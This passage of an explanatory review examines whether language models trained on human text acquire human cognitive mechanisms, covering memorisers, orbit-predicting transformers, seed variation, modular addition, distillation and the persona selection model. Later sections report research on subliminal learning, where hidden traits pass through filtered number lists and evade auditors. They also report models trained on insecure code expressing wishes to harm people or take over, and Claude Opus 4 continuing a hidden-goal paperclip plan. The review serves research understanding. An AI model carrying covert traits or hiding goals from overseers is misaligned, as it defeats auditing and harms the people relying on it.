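The study is also relevant to the human-data claim. The researchers asked 22 native English speakers to choose endings for the invented words. The analogy model that counted types matched the majority choice best, at 76% for -ive and 64% for -ous. GPT-J matched it at 63% and 50%, and GPT-4, a much stronger model at the time, at only 44% and 40%. Both GPT models had learned from human writing, but they didn't generalise from it as people did.

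### How a memoriser can look abstract

A 2026 exchange about a different model shows the risk of inferring a mechanism from a pattern in behaviour. Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, asked whether the language model GPT-2 small learns facts about classes of words before facts about individual words. They used verbs like "give" and "sell", which take a recipient after "to", and verbs like "go" and "walk", which take a place. They compared the model's next-word predictions after different verbs at many points during training. The predictions began to differ between the two classes about 50 training steps before they began to differ between verbs within a class. A simple program that counted which words occurred near each verb showed the opposite order. Jian and Manning concluded that the model has a bias towards abstraction.

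Houghton and Kapatsinski (2026), in *Exemplars in Disguise*, built learners that can't abstract at all, because they estimate each verb's predictions only from that verb's own examples. If a word has followed the verb c times out of n, one of these learners gives it the probability

(c + k) / (n + kV)

where V is the vocabulary size, here 1,000, and k controls how cautious the learner is. Before seeing anything, it gives every word a probability of 0.001. After one observation, a learner with k = 0.001 raises the observed word to about 0.5, but a learner with k = 1 raises it only to about 0.002. The researchers ran simulations with artificial verbs in two classes and applied Jian and Manning's criteria.

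| k | Classes separate first | Individual verbs separate first | Tie or no result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0% | 98% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 41% | 19% |
| 1 | 70% | 17% | 13% |

A cautious memoriser usually seems to learn the classes first because the two criteria differ. The test for classes requires only that a verb be closer to its own class than to the other, by any margin. The test for individual verbs requires the average difference within a class to pass a fixed threshold. Caution shrinks all the differences, which delays passing the second test more than the first.

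This result is consistent with Hofmann and colleagues' conclusion and supports their starting point, that regular behaviour isn't evidence of a rule. But it weakens the kind of inference they made, because it shows that changing one adjustable number can reverse which theory a memoriser seems to support. For GPT-J, switching from tokens to types has a similar effect.

Houghton and Kapatsinski add a more basic worry that the question of whether a neural network stores examples or rules may not have a clear answer. Part of what makes GPT-J's predictions for "give" distinctive is what "give" shares with "sell", and the same weights encode both, so GPT-J may not store examples and rules separately. They claim only that this evidence can't establish that language models have abstractions, not that the models lack them.

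### From data to structure through the loss

A more general approach is to explain why training finds one solution rather than another. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025), a position paper on AI safety, argues that patterns in the data shape a network's loss, that the loss guides training towards certain internal structures, and that these structures determine what the network does in new situations. It also argues that developers who try to control a model through its data need to understand each of these links, because two networks can do equally well on the training data and behave differently elsewhere.

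The best-developed theory of the middle link comes from Sumio Watanabe's work on Bayesian learning. Imagine starting with a probability for every possible setting of the weights and updating on n examples. The final probability of a region of similar settings is proportional to a quantity Z, with

−log Z ≈ nℓ + λ log n

where ℓ is the average loss at the best point in the region and λ measures its complexity. λ is lower when the weights can vary more without raising the loss. Suppose a simple solution has a loss 0.01 higher than a complex one, but its λ is lower by 10. The log-odds in favour of the simple solution are then 10 log n − 0.01n. With 1,000 examples this is about 59, so the simple solution is overwhelmingly more probable even though it is less accurate. With 10,000 examples it is about −8, and the complex solution is ahead by about 2,700 to 1.

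The transformers that tracked five processes separately before expanding followed a similar course, but this is only suggestive because the formula describes Bayesian updating and ordinary training works differently. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge this difference, and regard the theory as a useful guide to real networks but not a proven account of them.

Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, turned these ideas into a measurement called a susceptibility. It estimates how a component of a network would respond if the training data shifted slightly, for example towards computer code. In practice, the researchers make many small random changes to the component's weights, favouring changes that keep the loss low. They record the overall loss L and the loss ℓ on one particular token, and calculate

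χ = −Cov(L, ℓ − L)

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together. The researchers then subtract each component's average over all tokens. If the result is negative, changes that damage the component also tend to make the token less likely, which suggests that the component helps to predict it. A positive result suggests that the component works against that token.

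They applied this to a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters and 16 attention heads, which pass information between positions in the text. They took 20,000 tokens from each of several kinds of text, such as code, and looked for the main patterns in the heads' susceptibilities. These patterns corresponded to recognisable features of text, including the starts and ends of words, spacing, closing brackets and repeated sequences. The method also picked out the heads that earlier work had identified as an induction circuit, which continues a sequence that has appeared before. If "Prior Art" occurs early in a text, this circuit makes the model more likely to predict "Art" the next time "Prior" appears.

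This does link the data to components, but it requires full access to the weights, so it isn't a prediction made before looking inside. A single pattern also accounted for 99% of the variation in the second layer. The susceptibilities correlated very little with the effect of removing a head, which is the more usual way to find out what a head does. Baker and colleagues take this as a sign that their measure provides new information, but it also leaves open which of the two measures describes a head's role better.

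In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) are optimistic that researchers will eventually predict important properties of trained networks from first principles. But they call current understanding "primitive", and the predictions they describe mostly concern broad averages. Such a theory could predict how a network's loss will fall during training without explaining how the network turns "selfish" into "selfishness".

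### Planetary orbits without Newton's law

In the Mess3 experiments, researchers looked for what an ideal predictor needs. People often hope that a network that predicts data well has also learned the process that produced the data. Planetary motion is a good test case because a planet's position can be predicted without knowing why it moves as it does. Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, which is enough to predict where a planet will be. Newton explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applies to falling apples and tides.

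In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated 10 million solar systems using Newton's laws and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the planets' positions. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999 on solar systems it had not seen.

The researchers tested whether the model had learned Newton's mechanics by training it further on small new tasks and observing how it extrapolated. They apply the same method in a simpler example, where a network reads a series of left and right moves along a line of five squares. They label each square 0 or 1 at random, train the network on a few sequences, each paired with the label of its final square, and then test it on new sequences. Repeating this with many random labellings shows how the network groups its inputs. If it groups them by final square, sequences that end on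 the same square should get the same label, and sequences that end on different squares should often get different ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer scored 0.48 on the first test and 0.68 on the second, although its predicted moves were always legal.

For the orbits, the relevant state is the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. Across 100 new tasks based on this state, the transformer often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones. The researchers also trained it to output the force on a planet, which Newton's law gives as Gm₁m₂/r², where G is a constant, m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance. Its predictions were poor, and a program that searched for a formula to fit them found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't involve distance.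 The same search recovered Newton's law from a predictor that had been given the true state.

These formulas shouldn't be taken literally, because a search program will return some formula even when nothing simple fits. The finding is that no single law described the transformer's answers. Vafa and colleagues think it relied on separate rules of thumb for different cases. Their experiments with the board game Othello hint at what such a network learns instead. When they trained networks to output the full board, the boards were often wrong in ways that left the legal next moves unchanged, so the networks had recovered enough of the board to predict the next move.

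This need not conflict with the XOR experiment, where a transformer kept distinctions that made no difference to the next symbol, because the two studies measured different things. Shai and colleagues tested whether they could read the state from a network's activations, while Vafa and colleagues tested whether the network relied on the state when learning something new. A network could contain the information without using it for a new task.

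Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to the network's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token, so at the start of training, the representations of neighbouring positions were no more alike than those of distant ones. Even after training, positions could be read only roughly from the tokens' representations (R² = 0.86). Without accurate positions, the network couldn't calculate distances, which the law of gravity requires.

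The team then trained transformers on a simplified version of the task, using continuous coordinates and adding noise to the inputs so that small errors wouldn't build up. They varied how many past positions the network could see and tested what they could read from its activations.

| Past positions visible | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
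| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

When the network was given 100 positions from an orbit, it apparently fitted an ellipse to the whole path and continued it. Two positions covered too little of the path for it to do this well. But they are enough to predict the next position using Newton's laws, because the change between them gives the velocity and the force determines how the velocity changes next. Both kinds of network learned from the same orbits, and the one given more positions predicted more accurately. So even an investigator who knew everything about the data and the training goal couldn't have known which quantities to expect inside the network.

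In the two-position result, a network could score well on the force's two components without calculating a force as a separate step. Over short time steps, the force is nearly proportional to the next position minus twice the current one plus the previous one, so holding all three positions would be enough. Liu and colleagues read the force from the activations but do not report changing it to see whether the predicted orbit changes too.

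The training data also did little to favour computing Newton's forces over fitting ellipses. Vafa and colleagues left out the planets' pull on one another because it is so small, and Liu and colleagues simulated one planet at a time. Under those conditions an ellipse describes the path exactly, so a network can fit ellipses without losing accuracy. If the planets had been heavy enough to disturb one another's orbits, ellipses would no longer have matched the paths, and a network would have had to compute something closer to the forces.

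## Networks trained on the same data, or on another network's outputs

In the planet experiments, networks that learned from the same orbits computed different things because their inputs covered different amounts of the past. Other researchers have varied training runs much less, sometimes changing only the random seed, the number from which a program generates its random choices. If the data determined the mechanism, these networks should all work the same way.

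### One hundred copies of BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, took 100 copies of BERT, an early Google language model, and trained each further on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. The task was to judge whether the first sentence implies the second, as "Finally she turned back to him" implies "She turned to him". The copies differed only in the order in which they saw the pairs and in the starting weights of a small final layer.

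On new pairs from the same collection, all 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two copies gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average. The researchers then tested the copies on pairs in which the second sentence swaps the subject and object of the first. "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", but a network that ignores word order will classify the second sentence as implied. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66%, where guessing would give 50%.

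The copies fell into groups that also differ internally. On the lexical overlap pairs, which include these swaps, the better copies relied on syntax and the others treated a sentence roughly as a bag of words, according to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023). *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) compared the copies' weights and found that the loss on ordinary MNLI pairs rises to a peak and then falls along the straight line between a copy from one group and a copy from the other. Someone with the weights and some ordinary MNLI pairs could therefore sort most of the copies into two groups without testing them on swapped sentences.

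D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, called the general problem underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different networks that do equally well on new examples of the same kind. They distinguish underspecification, which gives different networks different flaws, from a flaw in the data. For example, one network for diagnosing skin cancer relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions, and any network trained to predict well from those pictures would tend to rely on the ink. D'Amour and colleagues changed arbitrary training details, such as the seed, in systems for vision, medical imaging, language and health records, and found variation caused by underspecification in all of them.

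These networks are old and small by current standards, and later results are mixed. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-token probabilities of language models trained from different seeds. The models' predictions first converged, then diverged sharply, then slowly converged again, except in the smaller models, which never reconverged. Larger models reconverged faster. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) used the susceptibilities developed by Baker and colleagues to study the internals of four small models with different seeds. It found very similar large-scale structure, but examined only one of the four closely.

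Fine-tuning still produces a lot of variation. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) found that changing the seed altered both the overall scores of large language models and their answers to individual questions. Models with equal scores can still differ greatly in their answers, since two models that each get 60% of the questions right may both be right on only 20% of them. Outliers also occur when models train from scratch. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) describes repeated training runs that were mostly stable, though a few went differently.

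So larger models may vary less from seed to seed, at least in their predictions on ordinary text. But the BERT copies also agreed on ordinary text, and disagreed only where the training data did not determine which rule was right.

### Different architectures, different rules

Kharitonov and Chaabouni (2020), in *What they do when in doubt*, left the rule open on purpose. They trained networks on just four examples:

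| Input | Output |
| --- | --- |
| aaaabaaaa | b |
| aaaaaaaaa | a |
| bbbbabbbb | a |
| bbbbbbbbb | b |

A network could learn to output either the middle symbol, which treats the string as nested around a centre, or the fifth symbol from the left. Both rules fit all four examples, but they give different outputs on a shorter string such as aabaa, where the middle symbol is b and the fifth is a. The researchers trained each type of network 100 times and counted the runs that followed one of the rules perfectly on strings of other lengths.

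| Network | Middle symbol | Fifth symbol |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Convolutional | 0% | 100% |
| Transformer | 69% | 0% |
| LSTM with attention | 30% | 0% |
| LSTM without attention | 5% | 0% |

A convolutional network applies the same small filter at every position, and an LSTM is a recurrent network that reads one symbol at a time. Most of the LSTM runs followed neither rule perfectly. To measure which rule they favoured, Kharitonov and Chaabouni added up −log p over each rule's answers, where p is the probability a network gave each answer as it gradually learned them. For the LSTM without attention, the total was 31 for the middle rule and 62 for the fifth-symbol rule, so this network also learned the middle rule more easily.

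An architecture's inductive bias also depends on the data. In another task, the only training example was a row of a's paired with an equally long row of b's. Convolutional networks and transformers nearly always memorised the output and repeated it for any input. With 40 letters in each row, at least 99% of LSTM runs instead learned to output as many b's as there were a's, but none did with 10 letters.

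Four examples, or one, is an extreme case, and more data would rule out more rules, but no finite set of examples fully determines a rule that covers new ones. *No Such Thing as a General Learner* (2024) argues that a learner with no biases could at best reproduce its training data. Even the right data don't guarantee a stable result. In *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024), language models that scored equally well on familiar sentences settled on a rule about sentence structure or one about word order, depending on the random seed, while others kept switching between the two during training.

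### Two ways to add on a clock face

The networks in these experiments gave different answers to some inputs. Modular addition, in which numbers wrap round like hours on a clock (modulo 12, 10 + 3 = 1), allows a stricter test. It has so few possible inputs that researchers can confirm two networks answer all of them correctly, then compare how they compute the answers.

Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out in 2023 how a small transformer does this. It places the numbers on a circle, which for modulo 12 means 30 degrees apart, and adds the angles. Ten is at 300 degrees and three is at 90, which makes 390, or 30 after a full turn, and 30 degrees is the position of 1. The network stores each number as a pair of coordinates, cos A and sin A, so it has to add the angles using identities such as

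cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

This requires multiplying a coordinate of one number by a coordinate of the other, which attention can do. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, call this the clock algorithm. They describe another method, the pizza algorithm, that needs no such multiplication. It takes the point halfway between the two numbers and works out which line through the centre of the circle that point is on. Here are three pairs that add up to 1:

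| Pair | Angles | Direction of midpoint | Distance from centre |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 and 1 | 0°, 30° | 15° | 0.97 |
| 5 and 8 | 150°, 240° | 195° | 0.71 |
| 10 and 3 | 300°, 90° | 15° | 0.26 |

The directions 15 and 195 degrees lie at opposite ends of the same line, and doubling either one gives 30 degrees, the position of 1. Every answer has its own line, and the lines cut the disc into slices like a pizza. A network can approximately double the angle t by using absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. It computes absolute values with ReLU units, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

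The pizza algorithm has trouble with pairs of numbers that are opposite each other on the circle, because their midpoint is always the centre, whatever their sum. On a clock face, for example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8 but a different sum. The trained networks added modulo 59, where no two numbers are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs still cause trouble. Networks compensate by using several circles that arrange the numbers in different orders. In one pizza network, a single circle gave the right answer for 32.8% of pairs, and three circles together for 91.4%.

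### How the algorithms were told apart

Zhong and colleagues trained an ordinary one-layer transformer and a version with constant attention, which always gives the two numbers equal weight. Both learned to add correctly and both placed the numbers on circles. For numbers a and b, modulus p and a circle on which neighbouring numbers are k steps apart, the two algorithms give a possible answer c these scores:

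clock: cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

pizza: |cos(πk(a − b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

Both scores are usually highest when c is the right answer. For the right answer, the clock score is always 1, but the pizza score shrinks as a and b approach opposite sides of the circle. The networks' scores for right answers depended strongly on a − b in the constant-attention network but not in the ordinary transformer. When the researchers kept only one circle in the constant-attention network, the pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in its scores and the clock formula for 75%.

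"The Clock and the Pizza" also tests how small changes to the stored coordinates of the two input numbers, a and b, affect the network's output scores. A pizza network uses only the midpoint of the two sets of coordinates, so moving a or b should have the same effect. On a scale where 1 means identical effects, the constant-attention network scored 0.99 and the ordinary transformer scored 0.33.

The dependence on a − b is visible in a network's output scores, so an investigator who can see them has some evidence about its algorithm without internal access. The answers alone provide no such evidence, because both networks add perfectly. The nudges and the isolated circles require internal access.

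To see what determines which algorithm a network learns, Zhong and colleagues varied how much of the ordinary attention it kept, from none to all. Networks with little attention mostly learned the pizza algorithm, while those with a lot mostly learned the clock. In wider networks the switch came at a higher level of attention. The researchers attributed this to width helping the linear layers more than it helps attention. Some networks seemed to mix the two methods, and many used neither. Only 34% of the successful one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles, as did between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. Zhong and colleagues left most of these other solutions unexplained.

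### Whether the clock exists

Two later papers from an overlapping team dispute that these are different algorithms. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, describe both as versions of a method related to the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, if a number from 0 to 11 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 3, it must be 1, 4, 7 or 10. If it also leaves remainder 2 when divided by 4, it must be 2, 6 or 10, so it is 10. A prime modulus such as 59 has no such divisors, but each group of units can still respond to a set of roughly equivalent answers, and the right answer is the one that appears in every group's set.

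At this level of description, almost any network that combines several circles will count as using the same algorithm. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, make a more specific objection. They plotted the inputs to all the first-layer units tuned to one circle, for every pair of numbers. The clock account predicts that the points will form a circle, and the pizza account predicts a filled disc. The points formed a filled disc, even in a clock network that Zhong and colleagues had released. After examining hundreds of trained networks, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock "does not occur naturally in practice".

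The original contrast was probably too sharp. The differences that Zhong and colleagues measured in the output scores still need an explanation, but they may be differences of degree within one method. Changing a network's design can still alter the representation. When Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues fed the two numbers into a network side by side instead of adding their coordinates first, the points formed a torus, the surface of a ring. The disc is a flattened version of the torus, so the team counts both as the same family of solutions. The two solutions would probably not be strongly equivalent in Buller's sense, because flattening merges states that are separate on the torus.

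The number of units that do the work can vary too. Sager, Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, trained pairs of networks to add modulo 31 from the same data and the same starting weights. One network learned in the usual way. In the other, the researchers rescaled the learning signal so that every unit in the first hidden layer received an equally strong one. They then calculated an effective number of units,

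(a₁ + … + aₙ)² / (a₁² + … + aₙ²)

where aⱼ is the overall size of unit j's outgoing weights. If half the units have equal weights and the rest have none, this gives half the total. Out of 256 units, the usual training used about 154 and the modified training about 254. Both networks used the same periodic method, with test accuracies of 99.8% and 97.6%. The spread-out networks coped better when the researchers deleted units, while the concentrated ones learned subtraction about twice as fast. Neither difference would show up in a test of addition.

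### Students that copy a teacher's outputs

Training one network on another's outputs is a more direct test of whether outputs carry a mechanism with them. Developers often do this, under the name of distillation, to make a small "student" model from a large "teacher". The student usually learns from the teacher's probabilities, which contain more information than its top answer. If the teacher gives a picture probabilities of 0.70 for cat, 0.25 for fox and 0.05 for car, the student can learn that the animal looks somewhat like a fox. Training minimises

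Σ p log(p/q)

where p is the teacher's probability for each label and q is the student's. A student that swaps the figures for fox and car still answers "cat", but its loss is 0.32 instead of zero.

Students often fail to match even the teacher's predictions. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) distilled an image classifier into a student with the same architecture, so a perfect match was possible, but the student's predictions were often very different from the teacher's. Adding artificial images to the training set brought the student's predictions closer to the teacher's but lowered its accuracy on real test images.

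*Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) also found that students never agreed 100% with teachers of the same design. On small datasets, students that agreed more with their teachers gained more from distillation. For language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that distillation made students' responses more like their teachers' than ordinary fine-tuning did, but this similarity was only weakly related to the students' performance.

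Even a close match in outputs would not determine the mechanism, as Beiser and colleagues showed with their imitators. Distilled language models often can't copy their teacher's circuits component by component, because they have fewer components. *What Survives Distillation?* (2026) compares GPT-2, which has 12 layers, with DistilGPT-2, a student with six. The student has no direct counterpart to the teacher's upper layers, so if it performs a task for which GPT-2 uses those layers, it must do the computation elsewhere. *Distilled Circuits* (2025) likewise examines the student's internals to trace how the teacher's computations were restructured, rather than inferring this from the student's outputs.

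Researchers can try to transfer a particular mechanism directly from one network to another. *Circuit Distillation* (2025) pairs attention heads in an 8-billion-parameter Llama teacher with heads in a 1-billion-parameter student, using a task that involves tracking objects in a text. It then checks whether the paired heads have become more alike and whether they causally affect the student's answers. This method requires access to the internals of both models and prior knowledge of the teacher's circuit.

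### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

Distillation can also transfer more than anyone intended. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. In the procedure described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a researcher instructs a teacher model to love cats, then asks it to continue lists of random numbers such as "845, 778, 982". A filter removes any reply that contains something other than numbers. A student model trained on the remaining lists never sees the instruction about cats, but it sometimes becomes much more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal.

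A toy network with two weights shows how this can happen. Suppose its score for some number is w₁ + w₂, its score for "cat" is w₂, and both weights start at 0. Training the teacher to say "cat" raises w₂ to 1, which also raises the teacher's number score to 1. A student with the same starting weights then learns to match that number score. Both weights contribute equally to the score, so training raises them equally and stops when each is 0.5. The student's cat score has risen to 0.5, although "cat" never appeared in its training data. In a student wired so that its cat score is −w₂, the same data would lower that score to −0.5.

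Cloud and colleagues proved a more general result for students and teachers that start from the same weights. A simple version for small changes goes as follows. Let Δ be the change in the teacher's weights, and let J be the matrix that converts small changes in the weights into changes in the outputs on the number prompts. The teacher's outputs then change by JΔ. If the student takes one gradient step towards those outputs, using squared error, its weights change by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the step size. The overlap between the two changes is

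Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η|JΔ|²

which can't be negative. Whatever the prompts are about, the student's step never points away from the teacher.

### How much depends on a shared start

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between independently initialised models, which suggested that a shared initialisation was necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that transfer can occur without one, although sharing one can matter a great deal. They used versions of Pythia, a small open language model, that differed in their initial weights, the order of their original training data, or both. The table shows how many students were more likely than any control student to name the teacher's animal, and how far those students exceeded their own controls.

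| Shared by teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise, percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same finished model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Initial weights, not data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Data order, not initial weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

Starting the teacher and student from the same finished model helps transfer more than starting them from only the same random weights. In OLMo, a second family of models, sharing only the initial weights gave no advantage over sharing nothing. When students learned from the teacher's full probabilities instead of its number lists, pairs with the same starting model had no consistent advantage. Those probabilities include the ones for animal names, and removing the names from the calculation greatly reduced the transfer, so it happened partly through the names themselves.

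The effect can be fragile. Nief and colleagues trained students with LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them. The effect was strongest for corrections of intermediate size and vanished when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues did get transfer in Pythia when training all the weights, so the effect doesn't always require LoRA. In Nief and colleagues' experiments, it also depended on the instructions that came before each question. After one round of training, a student named the wolf 50.4% of the time with the instructions it had trained with and 12.9% with none, compared with 8.9% before training. An auditor who tested a student with the wrong instructions could therefore easily miss the trait.

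### Why the content of the data is a poor guide

A person reading the number lists would not guess that training on them might make a model favour cats. Whether it does depends on the student, as the toy network shows, so the trait isn't a property of the lists alone. The teacher's behaviour isn't enough to predict the effect either. Tang and colleagues trained teachers to favour bears using documents that stated the preference at the beginning or at the end. Both groups of teachers favoured bears about equally, but those trained on documents that stated it at the beginning passed on much less of the preference.

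*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) recounts evidence that much of the signal is in rare positions where teachers with different traits would have written different tokens, and that hiding those positions from the student mostly prevents the transfer. Tang and colleagues generated new lists that matched a Pythia teacher's lists only in how often each number appeared. These lists kept between 40% and 92% of the effect in Pythia, but a similar method kept only 5% to 36% in OLMo.

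Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, tested whether the link between animals and numbers depends on meaning. For example, a cat-loving model might write more nines because cats are said to have nine lives. Adding random noise to the weights should weaken a link of this kind, but when they added the same noise to teacher and student, the effect became 1.9 times stronger in Gemma and 1.3 times stronger in Llama. This suggests that accidental connections in the weights carry much of the signal. Meaning may still play some part, since Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found that students sometimes acquire a trait similar to the teacher's instead of the same one.

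Hadley and Gultepe also found that the same trait can have different mechanisms. They gave some teachers a written instruction and others a steering vector, a fixed set of values added to the model's activations. Both kinds of teacher produced students that favoured the chosen animal. In the students of steered teachers, training had added something close to the steering vector at the layer where the researchers had applied it to the teacher. The students of instructed teachers showed nothing similar. The students had therefore picked up some information about how their teacher worked from its number lists, but the researchers could detect this only by examining the students' activations.

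An auditor with both the original model and the data can do better than one who only reads the data. Hadley and Gultepe found that, for steered teachers, the direction in which training on the lists would move the original model's weights was detectably related to the hidden trait.

### Human teachers

These experiments bear on the human-data claim because a language model trained on human text is like a student network whose teachers are people. A distilled student may not match its teacher's answers even when it has the same architecture and is trained on the teacher's full output probabilities. A language model learns only from the words people wrote, and its architecture is very different from a brain's. If outputs don't reliably transfer a mechanism between two similar networks, training a model on human text is not enough to show that it works like a person.

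Subliminal learning gives little support to the idea that human writing carries hidden traces of human minds which a model absorbs along with the words. The mathematical argument requires the student to start with the teacher's weights, and no language model starts as a copy of a brain. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that transfer between unrelated models can occur when the prompts cover a broad range of topics, as human writing does, but those teachers and students were all language models. The mathematical argument applies much better when a developer trains a new version of a model on an earlier version's outputs.

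The analogy is also consistent with a model learning far more from human text than from lists of numbers. People write openly about what they want, how they feel and how they solve problems, so a model can learn about human traits from the content. The amount and variety of the text may matter too, since Beiser and colleagues' imitators recovered a network's weights once they had the right queries. But those imitators had the same kind of units as the original, and the researchers chose queries that would expose how the units worked, whereas nobody selected the world's writing for that purpose.

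## The argument that predicting human text produces human cognitive functions

Copying human writing is not enough to show that language models acquire human cognitive functions, since student models trained on a teacher model's outputs often fail to acquire its mechanism. A stronger argument is that, because human writing is hard to predict, a system that predicts it well must have learned a lot about the minds that produced it.

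### Three versions of the claim

The burden of proof for this argument depends on what it means to reproduce a cognitive function. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of continuing a worked solution to 347 × 28. Many people would calculate 347 × 8 = 2,776 and 347 × 20 = 6,940, then add the two to get 9,716. A language model could resemble these people in its behaviour, the roles of its internal states, or its algorithm.

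The behavioural version of the claim is that the model gives the same outputs as people, including their mistakes. Asked to multiply 347 by 28, it would usually answer 9,716 and occasionally 3,470, which is what a pupil gets by multiplying by 2 instead of 20 in the second step.

The functional version requires internal states that play the same roles as people's. Some state would hold 2,776 while the model worked on the rest of the calculation, and changing that state to 2,786 would raise the answer by 10. Feelings can have roles too. A state would play part of the role of frustration if repeated failure caused it and it made the model more likely to give up.

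The algorithmic version requires the same steps in the same order, which is roughly strong equivalence. A model that held 2,776 might still not meet this requirement, because it might have reached that number by calculating 350 × 8 and subtracting 3 × 8.

A model that runs the same algorithms as people will also have states with the same roles and behave the same way, but the reverse doesn't follow. Block's table of conversations would behave as people do without having states with those roles or running those algorithms.

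### The argument in steps

The argument has three premises:

1. What people write depends on their cognitive functions, such as memory, reasoning and emotion.
2. Predicting text accurately requires a model of whatever the text depends on.
3. Training on enough human text finds such a model.

The conclusion is that a language model trained on enough human text reproduces human cognitive functions.

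Premise 1 is clearly true, but it is about people, so it doesn't support any version of the claim on its own. Writing also leaves out much of the thinking behind it. A mathematician may spend a year on a proof and then publish two pages that present the steps in a different order from the one in which she found them. Predicting those pages requires modelling the finished proof, and modelling the year of work behind it adds little.

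Premise 2 supports the functional version. Marks and colleagues describe a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. Anyone continuing the story has to keep track of what each knows and wants. Shai and colleagues showed experimentally that small transformers track hidden variables that help with prediction. But tracking a variable doesn't require computing it in the original way. Liu and colleagues trained transformers on the same orbits, and some fitted ellipses while others computed something close to forces. Premise 2 therefore gives almost no support to the algorithmic version.

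Premise 3 is easiest to confirm for behaviour, because loss on new text directly measures how well the model predicts what people write. Whether training also finds internal states that play the same roles as human ones depends on its inductive bias. Vafa and colleagues' transformer, for example, predicted the motion of planets almost perfectly without relying on any single law of gravity.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion follows only if modelling a cognitive function amounts to having it. This is plausible for multiplication, because a system that can predict the right answer to any new problem has to work it out somehow. It is less plausible for jealousy, because a novelist can work out what a jealous character will do next without being jealous.

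### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, compare a language model to an author of this kind. In pre-training, the stage in which it learns to predict text, the model learns to simulate many personas, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems. The later stages, called post-training, refine one persona, which they call the Assistant. When someone types a question, the model continues a dialogue in which the Assistant speaks next. Marks and colleagues credit the idea to earlier writers, including Andreas and janus, who both discussed it in 2022.

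On this view, the human-data claim is about the Assistant character rather than the network. Marks and colleagues consider it risky to attribute beliefs and goals to the network, but sensible to attribute them to the Assistant, as a reader does with Linda and David. The network has to keep track of the Assistant's psychology to write its lines. This is a functional claim about a character, and it doesn't specify the steps the network uses.

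Their main evidence comes from how training generalises. Researchers who trained a model to write insecure code found that it also began to express a wish to harm people or take over the world. Marks and colleagues explain this by asking what sort of character would write such code. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the odds are 99 to 1 that the Assistant is helpful rather than malicious, and that a malicious programmer is 50 times as likely to insert a security flaw. After one example, the odds are about 2 to 1 that it is helpful, and after two they are about 25 to 1 that it is malicious. If the user asked for insecure code, both characters would supply it, so the odds would not change. Models trained on the same code with such a request added did not become broadly misaligned.

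Researchers trained a model on many versions of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, although its training data contained no examples of Pangolin doing so. Researchers have also found internal features that activate when ordinary text shows a character trait and that can produce the same trait in the Assistant.

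The characters a language model imitates need not be human. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's answer with a thought about hiding its secret goal, the model continued with a plan to make paperclips, a stock goal in stories about AI takeover. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training encouraged this. If they are right, the model took the goal from fiction, and fictional characters may not accurately reflect how human minds work.

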